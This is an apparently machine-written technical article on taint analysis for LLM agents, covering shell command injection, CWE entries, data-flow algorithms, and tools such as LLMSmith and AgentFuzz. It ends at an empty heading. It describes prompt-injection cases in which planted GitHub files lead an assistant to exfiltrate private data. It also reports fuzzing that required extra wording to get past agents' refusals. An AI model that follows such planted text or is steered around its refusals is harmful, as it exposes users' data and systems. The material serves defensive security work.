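# Tracking model output to system commands: taint analysis, and why denylists of shell commands fail

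## How text from a model becomes a command on a computer

Taint analysis checks whether data from an untrusted party can reach an operation where it could do harm. Security engineers developed much of it for ordinary applications, where the data might come from a web form and the operation might be a database query. It also applies to agents, which are programs that carry out actions chosen by a language model. Those actions often include running commands, opening files and sending network requests, and the developer cannot know in advance what text the model will produce.

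A denylist is one way to guard an agent. It blocks listed commands or patterns and allows everything else. Denylists are weak, largely because the shell, the program that interprets a command line, rewrites text before running it, so the command that runs can differ from the text the filter checked.

### From the prompt to the system call

Suppose a user asks an agent how many lines `notes.txt` has. The agent first assembles a prompt from the user's question, the earlier conversation and a description of each tool the model may use. Each description has a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, the part of the prompt that holds standing instructions, so the model receives them as text, like the rest of the prompt.

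The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In simplified form, the call here is:

```json
{"name": "count_lines", "arguments": {"path": "notes.txt"}}
```

Nothing has run yet, because a model only emits a request and other code performs the operation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The agent decodes the arguments, finds the function with the matching name and calls it. In OpenAI's Python example this takes a few lines, and the string the model wrote reaches the function unchanged. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls follow the schema reliably, but a schema that requires only a string allows any string.

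If the function starts another program, the operating system receives a system call, which is a request from a running program to the system's kernel. On Linux the call is `execve`. According to Ubuntu's *execve*, it takes the location of a program file, an array of argument strings and an array of environment settings, and it replaces the calling program with the new one. Python therefore first creates a child process, which makes the call. The array of argument strings is called the argument vector. Its first string is by convention the program's name, and the new program receives each string as a separate item.

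When the program finishes, the agent includes the program's output in the next request to the model. The model then either answers the user or makes another tool call. Anthropic describes this as a loop that continues as long as the model's replies end in tool calls. The output of one command is therefore part of the prompt from which the model generates the next.

Anthropic runs its web search and code-execution tools on its own servers and returns the results. An audit of the agent's source code will not find the line that starts those programs, because that line is in Anthropic's code.

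### A shell string and an argument vector

A short Python tool that counts the lines of a file will serve as the running example. The model chooses the path. The tool passes it to `wc`, a standard Unix program that counts lines when it receives the option `-l`. Either of these two functions could stand behind the tool call above:

```python
import subprocess

def count_lines_shell(path):
    result = subprocess.run(f"wc -l {path}", shell=True,
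                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout

def count_lines_argv(path):
    result = subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", path],
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

Both functions return the same answer for `notes.txt`, but in different ways. According to the documentation for Python's `subprocess` module, which both functions use, `shell=True` on a Unix-like system is equivalent to starting `/bin/sh` with the option `-c` and the whole string as its argument. The kernel therefore starts the shell first, and the shell determines what runs next. `count_lines_argv` doesn't use a shell, so the kernel starts `wc` directly with three strings: `wc`, `-l` and the path.

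The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), part of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, describes how a shell processes its input. The shell breaks the text into words and operators and parses these into commands. It then expands the words, for example by replacing a variable with its value or a wildcard with the names of matching files. Next, it carries out redirections, which take input from files or send output to them, and finally it runs the command. The shell applies each of these steps to the path as well as to the developer's text, because it receives both as a single string.

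Harmless file names are enough to show the effect:

| Path from the model | `count_lines_shell` | `count_lines_argv` |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `wc` counts `notes.txt` | `wc` counts `notes.txt` |
| `annual report.txt` | `wc` looks for two files, `annual` and `report.txt` | `wc` counts `annual report.txt` |
| `*.txt` | `wc` counts every matching file | `wc` looks for a file with the literal name `*.txt` |
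| `Q&A notes.txt` | `wc` looks for a file `Q`, and the shell looks for a program `A` to run on `notes.txt` | `wc` counts `Q&A notes.txt` |

The last row shows the security problem. A shell treats an ampersand as the end of one command and whatever follows it as another. Here the second command almost certainly fails, since few computers have a program called `A`. If the text after the ampersand had named a real program, the shell would have started it with all the agent's permissions. According to The Open Group's standard, the ampersand is one of fifteen characters that a caller must quote for the shell to treat them as literal text. Another fourteen need quoting in some circumstances, and a future version of the standard may add more such circumstances.

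A developer who keeps the shell has to do this quoting. Python's `shlex.quote` function does it, but only on some platforms. Without a shell, all characters can pass safely to the child process, though this guarantee is weaker on Windows. The Windows function for starting programs takes a single string, so Python has to join the argument list into one. Windows may also run batch files through a system shell even when the caller did not request one, and that shell then parses arguments that Python has not escaped.

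The argument vector determines only which program runs and where each argument begins and ends, so two further problems remain on every platform. `wc` still interprets its own arguments, so it can treat a path that begins with a hyphen as an option. The model can also still name any file that the agent has permission to read.

### Why honest people can still get hostile output

A dishonest user is the simplest threat. Prompts influence what a model writes, so passing its output unchecked to other components is like giving users indirect access to those components, according to OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks. An agent whose developer and only user are both honest is still at risk, for two reasons.

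The first is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that a model receives instructions and data in the same form and cannot reliably tell a retrieved document from a command to obey. The paper covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. Under MCP, a tool server, which is a program that offers tools to agents, supplies the descriptions of its own tools, and the model reads them when it decides what to call. An attacker who controls a tool description, an uploaded document or a reply from a web service can influence the agent without changing its code.

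Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which attackers added malicious files to public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A developer's assistant read one of the files through a repository tool, and the text in it led the assistant to use a second tool, which sent out sensitive data from private repositories. The developer had done nothing unusual. Shen and colleagues don't mention a shell, but if an agent read a stranger's file before calling `count_lines`, text in that file could steer the agent's choice of `path` argument in the same way.

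A model can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. It may misremember a file name, invent one, or correctly copy a real one into a place where it does damage. `Q&A notes.txt` is a valid file name, and a model that supplies it has answered the user's request, but `count_lines_shell` turns it into two commands. Such mistakes are less likely than an attack to produce a working harmful command, since nobody is trying to produce one, but a destructive command can do harm if it is simply given the wrong path.

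### The weakness classes

The flaw in `count_lines_shell` has long had an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaws maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Auditors use its numbers to classify what they find. MITRE's *CWE-78* covers a program that builds all or part of an operating-system command from externally influenced input and fails to neutralise special elements that could change the intended command. The input need only come from an upstream component, so the definition already covers input from a language model. A newer copy of the entry in a public vulnerability database, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an OS Command*, lists AI and machine-learning software, along with web servers, among the technologies where the weakness often occurs. One of its examples is a platform for handling language models that allowed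 command injection during training because it insecurely used the Python class underlying `subprocess.run`. Its "canonical example" is a web-server program from the 1990s that failed to neutralise the pipe character when it called a phonebook program.

MITRE distinguishes two forms of the weakness. In the first, the developer intends to run one fixed program and take only its arguments from outside, as with `wc`. In the second, outside input selects the entire command, though the developer never meant to give an untrusted party that choice.

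Members of the catalogue's AI Working Group added a class for language models in July 2024. MITRE's *CWE-1426* describes a product that uses a generative AI component, cannot directly control its output, and does not sufficiently check that output against the product's security, content or privacy policy. A program can have this weakness without command injection, or the reverse. Suppose `count_lines_shell` first checked that the file exists. `Q&A notes.txt` would pass, but the shell would still split it, so the command injection would remain. `count_lines_argv` has no command injection on Linux, but if the agent's policy puts some directories off limits, it lacks the check described in CWE-1426.

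MITRE discourages analysts from assigning CWE-1426 to real vulnerabilities and asks them to look first for an older entry that describes the root cause. It suggests CWE-78 for operating-system commands, CWE-94 where a component executes the model's output as code, and CWE-116 where the product should have escaped the output. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426, one of them in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, but because of MITRE's advice, that count doesn't show how common the fault is.

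Sources disagree about how new this is. Shen and colleagues call the steering of agents through text a new class of attack with no direct equivalent in classical software security. MITRE observes that many vulnerabilities attributed to prompt injection look like typical injection flaws, except that the dangerous input comes from a model rather than directly from the adversary. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which an attacker stores text that a later database query picks up. For commands, MITRE's comparison is more useful. The attacker's way in is new, because no earlier component could be persuaded to choose a different file, but the code that passes a string to a shell is the same and has the same remedy. Shen and colleagues also report an attack that doesn't need a model. In the client package `mcp-remote`, a malicious tool server could run commands on the user's machine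 by supplying a crafted web address during login.

### Tools that reach a shell by accident and tools built to run commands

Some tools are designed to start other programs. Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes one in which the model supplies a complete command line and the agent runs it in a shell that stays open between calls, so the working directory, variables and files persist. OpenAI's *Shell* describes a similar tool. Coding agents depend on such tools because a developer cannot list in advance every build, test and search that a task will require.

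A static analyser, which examines a program's code without running it, would correctly report a path from the model to the shell in a tool of this kind, but the developer already knows about that path. Using an argument vector would not fix the tool, because the model writes the whole command rather than supplying text that could corrupt a fixed one. The developer intends the model to choose the command, but prompt injection can let whoever wrote a web page the model has just read choose it instead, which the developer presumably does not intend. No edit to the line that starts the shell can prevent this.

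Such a tool needs a policy that sets which commands may run, when a person must approve one, and what a running command can reach. Anthropic publishes a sample check that permits nine commands and rejects some shell operators, and calls it "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary". It considers isolation in a container or virtual machine the real control. OpenAI likewise tells developers to keep logs and always use a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach.

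The accidental case is an ordinary bug, and replacing `count_lines_shell` with `count_lines_argv` removes the injection. Finding the bug is harder, because in a real agent several files and a framework may separate the decoded tool call from the call to `subprocess.run`. An analyser has to connect the source, where untrusted data enters, to the sink, the operation that such data must not control. According to GCVE, automated static analysis can often detect this weakness, but it raises false alarms when it misses a proper check, and it can overlook commands that custom functions or third-party libraries run indirectly.

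## How taint tracking works

Taint tracking grew out of information-flow analysis, the study of where data in a program can end up. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave this problem a mathematical form that still fits today's tools. Denning was concerned with secrecy. A military system, for example, had to keep data in a top-secret file from reaching an unclassified one, even if the data passed through several programs first.

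Denning puts every object, such as a file or a variable, in a security class. A relation, written →, states which classes may flow into which, and an operator, written ⊕, gives the class of a value computed from several others. A program may store a value computed from a₁, ..., aₙ in an object b only if

class(a₁) ⊕ ... ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

Under a few mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound. This bound is the lowest class that data from both may enter, and ⊕ returns it.

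The smallest useful lattice has two classes, unconfidential and confidential, and one rule, that confidential data must not flow into an unconfidential object. Taint tracking uses the same lattice but calls the classes untainted and tainted. It treats a shell command as an untainted object, so tainted data must not enter it. In `"wc -l " + path`, the developer wrote the first string and the model wrote the second, so the combined string is tainted and must not be passed to a shell.

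Denning's model never lets data move from the confidential class back to the unconfidential one. Taint tracking needs an exception for sanitisers, which make tainted data safe, usually against only one kind of danger. Denning also describes lattices whose classes are sets of properties, such as medical and financial, and sets like these can record which dangers remain. A file path in a model's output could carry two marks, "unsafe in a shell" and "unsafe as a file name". Python's `shlex.quote` would remove the first mark and leave the second.

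### Taint as a question about a graph

An analyser represents the program as a graph. In CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, a node is a program element that carries a value at run time, such as an expression or a function parameter. An edge means data may flow from one node to another. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* distinguishes two kinds of edge. Ordinary data-flow edges preserve the value, as in `y = x`. Taint tracking adds edges for steps that derive a new value from an old one, as in `y = x + 1`.

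Four definitions complete the picture:

| Term | Definition | Example in the line-counting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A node whose value an untrusted party may have influenced | The decoded tool call |
| Sink | A node where a tainted value would be dangerous | The string given to `subprocess.run` with `shell=True` |
| Propagation rule | A rule that adds an edge from u to v when the program copies or derives v from u | Each part of a joined string has an edge to the whole |
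| Sanitiser | A node whose value the analyser treats as safe for a given sink, whatever flowed into it | The result of `shlex.quote` |

The analyser then checks whether the graph contains a path v₀ → v₁ → ... → vₙ in which v₀ is a source, vₙ is a sink and no node is a sanitiser. This is a reachability problem, like checking whether you can drive between two towns when some junctions are closed.

Tools let users supply these definitions. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* describes a CodeQL configuration with one predicate for sources and one for sinks. Optional predicates define sanitisers, which CodeQL calls barriers, and extra propagation steps. CodeQL's Python library already has a class for calls that execute operating-system commands. Semgrep, another widely used analyser, uses the same four parts and also requires only sources and sinks, according to its *Taint analysis* documentation.

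*Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (2026) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to follow by hand. The analysis keeps a set T of tainted variables and memory locations. Reading untrusted input into a variable adds that variable to T, and sanitising a variable removes it. A step that moves data taints its destination if and only if at least one of the locations it reads is in T. A sink leaves T unchanged, but the program leaks tainted data if the sink's argument is in T.

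### The algorithm

The following pseudocode builds the graph and searches it. The call graph in the pseudocode's second part records which functions each call may invoke.

```text
# 1. Edges inside each function
for each function f:
    for each statement in f that computes a value v:
        for each value u that v copies or derives from:
            add edge u -> v

# 2. Edges between functions, using the call graph
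for each call c:
    for each function g that c may invoke:
        if the code of g is available:
            add an edge from each argument of c to the matching parameter of g
            add an edge from each value that g returns to the result of c
        else if g has a summary:
            add an edge for each flow in the summary

# 3. Spread taint until nothing changes
for each source s:
    tainted  = {s}
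    to_visit = {s}
    previous = {}
    while to_visit is not empty:
        remove a node u from to_visit
        for each edge u -> v:
            if v is not in tainted and v is not a sanitiser:
                add v to tainted and to to_visit
                previous[v] = u

    # 4. Report
    for each sink k in tainted:
        report the path from s to k, read backwards through previous
```

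The loop always finishes because the program has a finite number of nodes and each one enters `tainted` at most once. For a single source, the search takes time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. Reps's *Program Analysis via Graph Reachability* gives the same bound for ordinary graph reachability.

The pseudocode reports one path for each pair of source and sink. It can't list every path, because a program with a loop can have infinitely many between the same two points. CodeQL has the same limit and reports a few representative paths for each pair, four by default, according to *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026). A developer who blocks every reported path may therefore leave another one open, and should run the analysis again after the fix.

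### A run by hand

The version of the line-counting tool below has a helper function that trims spaces from the path and a branch that supplies a default file when the path is empty. It leaves out the code that returns the answer to the model.

```text
 1  def clean(text):
 2      trimmed = text.strip()
 3      return trimmed
 4
 5  def count_lines(call):
 6      path = call["arguments"]["path"]
 7      name = clean(path)
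 8      if name == "":
 9          name = "notes.txt"
10      command = "wc -l " + name
11      subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The source is `call`, the decoded tool call, and the sink is the first argument of `subprocess.run` on line 11. The program assigns `name` twice, so the graph has a separate node for each assignment.

| Step | Edge that the analyser follows | Tainted variables afterwards |
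|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: `call` is the source | `call` |
| 1 | Line 6: `call` → `path` | `call`, `path` |
| 2 | Line 7: argument `path` → parameter `text` | `call`, `path`, `text` |
| 3 | Line 2: `text` → `trimmed`, through a summary of `strip` | `call`, `path`, `text`, `trimmed` |
| 4 | Lines 3 and 7: returned value `trimmed` → `name` (line 7) | `call`, `path`, `text`, `trimmed`, `name` (line 7) |
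| 5 | Line 10: `name` (line 7) → `command` | `call`, `path`, `text`, `trimmed`, `name` (line 7), `command` |
| 6 | Line 11: `command` → the sink | No change; the analyser reports the path |

The `name` assigned on line 9 is never tainted, because its value is a constant that the developer wrote. But when execution reaches line 10, either assignment to `name` may be the latest, so `command` has an edge from both, and one tainted edge is enough to taint it.

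If the developer changes line 10 to `"wc -l " + shlex.quote(name)`, and the analyser's rules list `shlex.quote` as a sanitiser for shell commands, the search stops after step 4 and reports nothing. The analyser relies on its rules to identify sanitisers correctly.

Replacing the shell string with the argument vector `["wc", "-l", name]` also removes the report, but for a different reason. The tainted name still reaches `subprocess.run`, but a rule that covers only shell strings doesn't treat that call as a sink. A separate rule that treats file access as a sink should still report the path.

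### Summaries for library code

Step 3 depended on a data-flow summary. `strip` is built into Python, so an analyser that reads only the developer's code won't find its implementation. A summary takes the place of the missing code by listing which of a function's inputs can influence which of its outputs. The summary for `strip` has one entry, from the input string to the result.

If the list is missing, the analyser could assume that every input influences every output. This misses nothing but spreads taint to places it would never reach in practice. Cao and colleagues explain that CodeQL instead propagates no taint through a call without a summary, which makes the analysis faster and reduces false alarms but misses some flows. Without a summary of `strip`, the run above would end after step 2 and the analyser would miss the flaw. A summary can also be incomplete, covering only some of a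 function's outputs. Cao and colleagues therefore consider it weak evidence of a fix when an alert disappears after an ordinary-looking edit.

Summaries also have to cover changes to existing objects. In an example from Semgrep, a program adds an untrusted value to a Python set, then takes an element out and passes it to a sink. The basic rule misses this flow because it does not specify that `s.add(x)` makes `x` an element of `s`. The user has to declare a propagator that moves taint from `x` to `s`. CodeQL users can add similar information in a data file. According to GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for Python*, each summary in the file specifies a function, an input, an output and a kind. A request to a language model also calls code that the analyser cannot read, so it needs a summary too.

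### When the order of statements matters

An analysis is flow-sensitive if it takes the order of statements into account. The difference decides the verdict on this program:

```python
path = call["arguments"]["path"]
path = "notes.txt"
subprocess.run("wc -l " + path, shell=True)
```

The second line overwrites the model's path, so the command is always the same. A flow-insensitive analysis keeps one mark for `path` throughout the program. Because tainted data enters `path` somewhere and `path` enters a shell command somewhere, the analysis raises a false alarm. A flow-sensitive analysis uses a separate node for each assignment, as the worked run did for `name`, and correctly reports nothing.

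When a program runs several threads at once, its statements can interleave in ways that their order in the file does not show. A flow-insensitive analysis covers these cases because it ignores statement order.

### When the caller matters

An analysis is context-sensitive if it keeps different calls to the same function apart. Here the developer calls `clean` twice, and only the second result goes into the command:

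```python
first = clean(call["arguments"]["path"])
second = clean("notes.txt")
subprocess.run("wc -l " + second, shell=True)
```

The program is safe, but the pseudocode above would report it. Both calls have an edge into the parameter `text`, and the value `clean` returns has an edge to both results. The search can therefore carry taint into `clean` from the first call and out to the result of the second. No execution does this, since a function always returns to the call that started it.

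*Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* (Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv, 1995) solves this problem with a method that searches only paths whose calls and returns match. The method labels the edge into a function from call number *i* with an opening bracket, (ᵢ, and the edge back to that call with a closing bracket, )ᵢ. A path is valid if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket with the same number. Some opening brackets may remain unmatched, because a path can end inside a function that has not yet returned. The false path in the example has the labels (₁ )₂, so the analyser discards it.

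To do this efficiently, the method works out how each function transforms data-flow facts, such as "`text` is tainted", and reuses the result at every call to that function. The set of facts must be finite, and the effect of several facts together must be the union of their separate effects. Simple taint rules meet the second condition. For example, a joined string is tainted if either part is tainted.

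Matching the brackets makes the analysis more precise but slower. If E is the number of edges in the program's control-flow graph and D is the number of facts, it takes time proportional to at most E × D³, compared with E × D² for a search that ignores the brackets. In early experiments on C programs with 70 to 142 facts, Reps and colleagues found that the precise method took at most 3.4 times as long.

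### Flows through a branch

So far taint has spread only when a program copied or computed a value. Tainted data can also influence a result by deciding which statement runs:

```python
if call["arguments"]["path"] == "todo.txt":
    target = "todo.txt"
else:
    target = "notes.txt"
subprocess.run("wc -l " + target, shell=True)
```

The model determines which command runs, but the developer wrote every character of both commands. Denning calls this an implicit flow and contrasts it with an explicit flow, in which a statement transfers the data directly. Her example is `if a = 0 then b := 0`, where b starts with a nonzero value. The final value of b shows whether a was 0, so information flows from a to b even if the assignment never runs. An analyser therefore cannot find all implicit flows by watching the assignments that a program executes.

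The algorithm above ignores implicit flows because an `if` statement carries no value and has no node, as in CodeQL's graph. An analyser could include them by treating every variable assigned inside a branch as derived from the condition. In the worked run, that rule would taint the constant on line 9 because the test on line 8 depends on the model's path.

Most practical tools don't do this. *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)* (2025) describes the restriction to direct flows as normal for practical static taint analysis and adopts it too. The main reason is the number of false alarms. King, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Implicit flows*, observe that the tools that had succeeded in finding security violations concentrated on explicit flows. They measured the alternative by running a checker called JLift, which tracks both kinds, on programs that handled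 passwords and cryptographic keys. The counts in *Implicit Flows* are:

| Kind of flow | Alarms | Real leaks | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit | 870 | 145 | 725 |
| Total | 887 | 162 | 725 |

A tool restricted to explicit flows would have raised no false alarms on these programs, but it would have found only about a tenth of the real leaks. Missing the other flows matters less for command injection than for secrecy, which King and colleagues were studying. Even one bit of a key can matter to an attacker seeking secrets, but an attacker injecting commands usually needs control over the text of a command, and choosing between two fixed commands doesn't give them that.

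An analyser that tracks only explicit flows can miss a program that rebuilds its input through branches. For example, code can compare each character of a path with every letter of the alphabet and append the matching constant, which produces a full copy of the path without any explicit flow from it. A hand-written decoder can work roughly this way, so an auditor who finds one between the model and a shell should read its code rather than rely on the analyser.

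### Why some errors are unavoidable

*In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits et al., 2015) explains that a sound analysis must overapproximate to stay tractable, so it covers everything a program can do and some things it never does. The paper uses "precision" to mean the degree to which an analysis avoids these spurious results. In taint tracking, a sound analysis finds every flow but may also raise false alarms, which a perfectly precise analysis would avoid.

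No analyser can achieve both for every program. Suppose `search` is a long computation that contains no sink:

```python
search()
subprocess.run("wc -l " + path, shell=True)
```

If `path` is tainted, this program has a dangerous flow exactly when `search` finishes. A perfect analyser would therefore have to determine whether an arbitrary computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) uses the same argument to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is secure in the strict sense that no execution causes a forbidden flow.

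They replaced that question with one that a compiler can check, which is whether the program contains statements that specify a forbidden flow, even if those statements can never run. This test is conservative, so it rejects some programs in which the forbidden flow cannot happen. In their example, a program checks that x is 0 and, inside that branch, makes an assignment only if x is not 0. The assignment can never run, but their method still rejects the program. The algorithm in this section would also reject it, because its graph doesn't record the conditions under which an edge applies.

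An analyser can remove some of these false alarms by reasoning about the values of variables. *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation*, for instance, tracks numerical facts about a program and discards taint on paths that those facts rule out. An analyser cannot remove every false alarm because, as Reps points out, whether a given path can execute is undecidable in general.

Commercial and open-source tools usually give up some soundness as well. According to *In Defense of Soundiness*, every practical whole-program analyser with a claim to precision and scale is unsound somewhere, and tool builders mostly treat soundness as an engineering choice. Missing library summaries are one place where CodeQL loses flows. GitHub lists other difficulties in building a complete graph:

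- Some call targets are known only at run time. An agent that looks up a function by the name in a tool call has this property.
- Two variables can refer to the same object, so a write through one changes what the other holds. Programmers call this aliasing.
- The graph of a large program can be very big and slow to compute.

According to the 2025 work on type-based taint checking, the main obstacle to analysing large programs is reasoning precisely about call graphs and aliasing. Many tools follow chains of fields, such as `request.body.path`, only up to a fixed length, because structures such as linked lists can produce endless chains. An analyser can shorten longer chains and stay sound, but it then confuses fields that the program keeps apart.

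An empty report therefore means that the tool found no unsanitised path in the graph it built. An auditor needs to know which calls and libraries that graph covered before treating the result as evidence of safety.

### Checking summaries written by a language model

Writing summaries by hand is slow, and a wrong summary can hide a real flow. Language models can write them quickly but also make mistakes, so in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) use a language model to propose each summary and a separate program to check it. They define a summary as sound if it covers every explicit flow that any call to the function can cause, including flows through the functions it calls in turn.

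Checking a proposed summary can be much easier than computing one. Their worked example is a function in the Go programming language that parses a web request, writes it to a log and returns an error value if parsing fails. The language model proposed a summary with a single flow, from the request to the log. The checker then worked as follows:

1. It listed every conceivable flow. The function receives the request and the log as references to shared objects, so it could change either one, and both count as outputs along with the returned error value.
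2. It removed the proposed flow from the list. Three flows remained, and the summary was sound only if none of them could happen: from the request to the error value, from the log to the error value, and from the log to the request.
3. It used quick analyses to rule these out. The error value is always a constant, so no data can flow into it, which left only the flow from the log to the request.
4. It examined the body of the function without analysing the functions that it calls. Instead, it worked out the least restrictive summaries those functions could have without allowing the remaining flow.
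5. It checked these new summaries in the same way. The parsing function needed no further work, because its summary already allowed every possible flow. For the logging function, the checker showed that the code never modifies the request, which completed the proof.

The error value depends on the request, because the function returns an error when the request has no content. This dependence is an implicit flow, which the method excludes.

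Kishor and colleagues tested the method on six Go codebases, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 97 summaries. Some of these described an interface, a set of operations that many types can implement, so the checker had to examine every implementation, 2,535 methods in all. It proved the summaries sound for 93% of the methods. It could not complete a proof for another 5%, or 118 methods, which may mean the summary was wrong or the checker was too imprecise. For the remaining 2%, it ruled out every unwanted flow, but the code used language features that could invalidate the reasoning.

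The 93% is less impressive than it appears. For more than 2,000 of the methods, the language model produced the most general summary, in which every input flows to every output, which needs no real proof. One codebase, Amazon's agent for managing cloud servers, accounted for 1,952 of the methods and all 118 failures.

The summaries' effect on the taint analysis is better evidence that they are useful. Overly general summaries should have produced new false alarms, but Kishor and colleagues found none. However, they had chosen test cases with few real flows and no false alarms to begin with. For three codebases, the analysis hit a 30-minute time limit without the summaries, but with them the soundness check and the taint analysis together took between 17 seconds and three and a half minutes for each codebase.

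Kishor and colleagues assumed in their proofs that existing summaries of Go's standard library are correct and that threads never access the same memory in conflicting ways. Each proof also applies only to the version of the program that was checked. Adding a new implementation of an interface can make an old summary wrong, so the checker has to run again after every change to the program. The language model needs to write the summary only once.

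## Treating the model's output as untrusted input

Taint analysis of a web application starts where a request arrives. In an agent, an analyser that starts there usually loses the trail. Take a program that asks a model which file a user means and then counts the file's lines:

```python
def count_lines(request):
    path = client.complete("Which file does this mean? " + request)
    subprocess.run("wc -l " + path, shell=True)
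```

Here `client.complete` stands for any function that sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply. If `request` is the source, taint stops at the prompt, because the model runs on another company's servers and the call has no data-flow summary. The analyser reports nothing, even though a user can influence the command.

The remedy is to make the return value of the model call a source. `path` is then tainted as soon as the model replies, and the search described in the previous section runs unchanged. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sinks also stay the same, since a shell is equally dangerous whoever wrote the text. The source in the earlier worked example was the decoded tool call. The tool call is part of the model's reply, so this change only moves the source back to the model call, which an analyser can look for in any program.

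After this change, the analyser taints the output of every model call, even those that no outsider can influence, because it no longer connects the prompt to the reply. To recover that connection, the analyser would have to model which parts of a prompt can carry over into the output.

### Finding the model calls

A web application typically receives requests through one framework, which holds the untrusted data in a few documented objects. Model calls are harder to list because each provider has its own library, and gateway libraries such as litellm put a common interface in front of several providers. Developers also write their own wrappers around either kind of library.

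To build the list of sources in *TaintP2X*, two researchers separately searched papers, technical reports and active code repositories, then merged their results, with a third settling disagreements. The list has 49 interfaces from model providers and 48 from gateways and agent frameworks. *TaintP2X* doesn't claim that these 97 sources are complete. Providers also rename and replace their interfaces, so anyone who adopts such a list has to maintain it.

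Wrappers need separate treatment because their names differ between programs. An analyser that follows returned values between functions can track taint out of a simple wrapper on its own. It loses the taint when it cannot determine which function a call invokes, such as when the program chooses a provider from a configuration file at startup. Marking the wrapper itself as a source avoids this problem.

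### LLMSmith: working backwards from dangerous functions

An earlier tool, LLMSmith, avoided listing model calls by starting at the sinks. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) used it to search frameworks, the libraries on which developers build agents, for remote code execution (RCE) vulnerabilities. These let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

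LLMSmith begins with a dangerous function such as `exec`, which runs a string as Python code. It searches the framework's files for the function's name, builds a call graph of only the matching files, and finds the functions that call `exec`. It then repeats the search for each caller until it reaches a function that application developers use directly or runs out of callers. Extra rules handle some calls that Python makes implicitly through class inheritance.

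Reading only the matching files made the search fast. LLMSmith extracted 51 call chains from 11 frameworks in about 44 seconds. PyCG, the call-graph tool it builds on, found 13 chains when run alone and exceeded a one-hour limit on four of the frameworks.

A call chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that any data travels between them. Liu, Deng and colleagues left out data-flow analysis to save time and checked the chains by hand. They could trigger arbitrary code execution through 44 of the 51 chains, a precision of 86%. The 2.0% false-positive rate in their paper counts only errors in extracting chains. Most of the seven chains that failed were extracted correctly, but an attacker couldn't use them because they couldn't reach the argument or because the framework had protections such as running the code in a container.

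The work uncovered 20 vulnerabilities, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. Three of the 20 don't depend on a model's reply, since a crafted web request or a loaded file triggers them. LLMSmith could find these three because it doesn't check where the data comes from, but for the same reason, a person has to sort out which chains matter.

In a separate test, the researchers successfully attacked 17 of 51 deployed applications. They succeeded with 14 of the 24 whose source code they had, compared with 3 of the 27 whose code they didn't have.

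### AgentFuzz: running the agent

Checking chains by hand becomes impractical when a tool produces hundreds of them. A different group, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, automated the check with fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for faults. Ordinary fuzzers alter bytes at random, which rarely yields a sentence that would lead a model to choose a particular tool. Their tool, AgentFuzz, writes its inputs in natural language instead:

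1. It uses CodeQL to find sinks and the call chains that lead to them.
2. A language model reads the names of the classes and methods in each chain and writes requests that should make the agent use that component.
3. AgentFuzz runs the agent and scores each request by how well its meaning fits the component and how close the run came to the sink.
4. It edits the most promising requests. One kind of edit changes what the request asks for, and another changes the data in it to satisfy conditions in the code, such as a word that the argument must contain.
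5. Hooks on the dangerous functions record whether a harmless test value arrives there.

AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities in 20 popular open-source agents with 828 calls to sinks. It raised no false alarms and took about two hours per vulnerability. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMSmith on these agents. Of its reports, 10 were right and 332 were wrong, a precision of 2.9%, compared with its 86% on frameworks. In many of the false reports, users could not control the sink's argument. In others, LLMSmith had matched unrelated functions by name or failed to detect a developer's check. LLMSmith also missed 25 vulnerabilities, 16 of them because its list of sinks held only three functions.

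AgentFuzz's own recall is less certain. The paper reports 97%, but this is measured against a reference set of 35 vulnerabilities, 34 of which AgentFuzz itself had found. A manual review of 83 sink calls that AgentFuzz had passed as safe gives a better indication. Users had no control over 78 of them, strict checks protected four, and one was a real vulnerability. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities across all 20 agents, though a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

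Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed that agent developers often tell the model to refuse dangerous requests where a check in code would have been suitable. The researchers could still exploit all 34 vulnerabilities, although 14 required extra wording to overcome the model's instructions or refusals. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might refuse more often. But an instruction in a prompt doesn't remove the path from the model's reply to the sink, so an analyser should not count it as a sanitiser. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) extends fuzzing to vulnerabilities that involve several tools in sequence.

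### TaintP2X step by step

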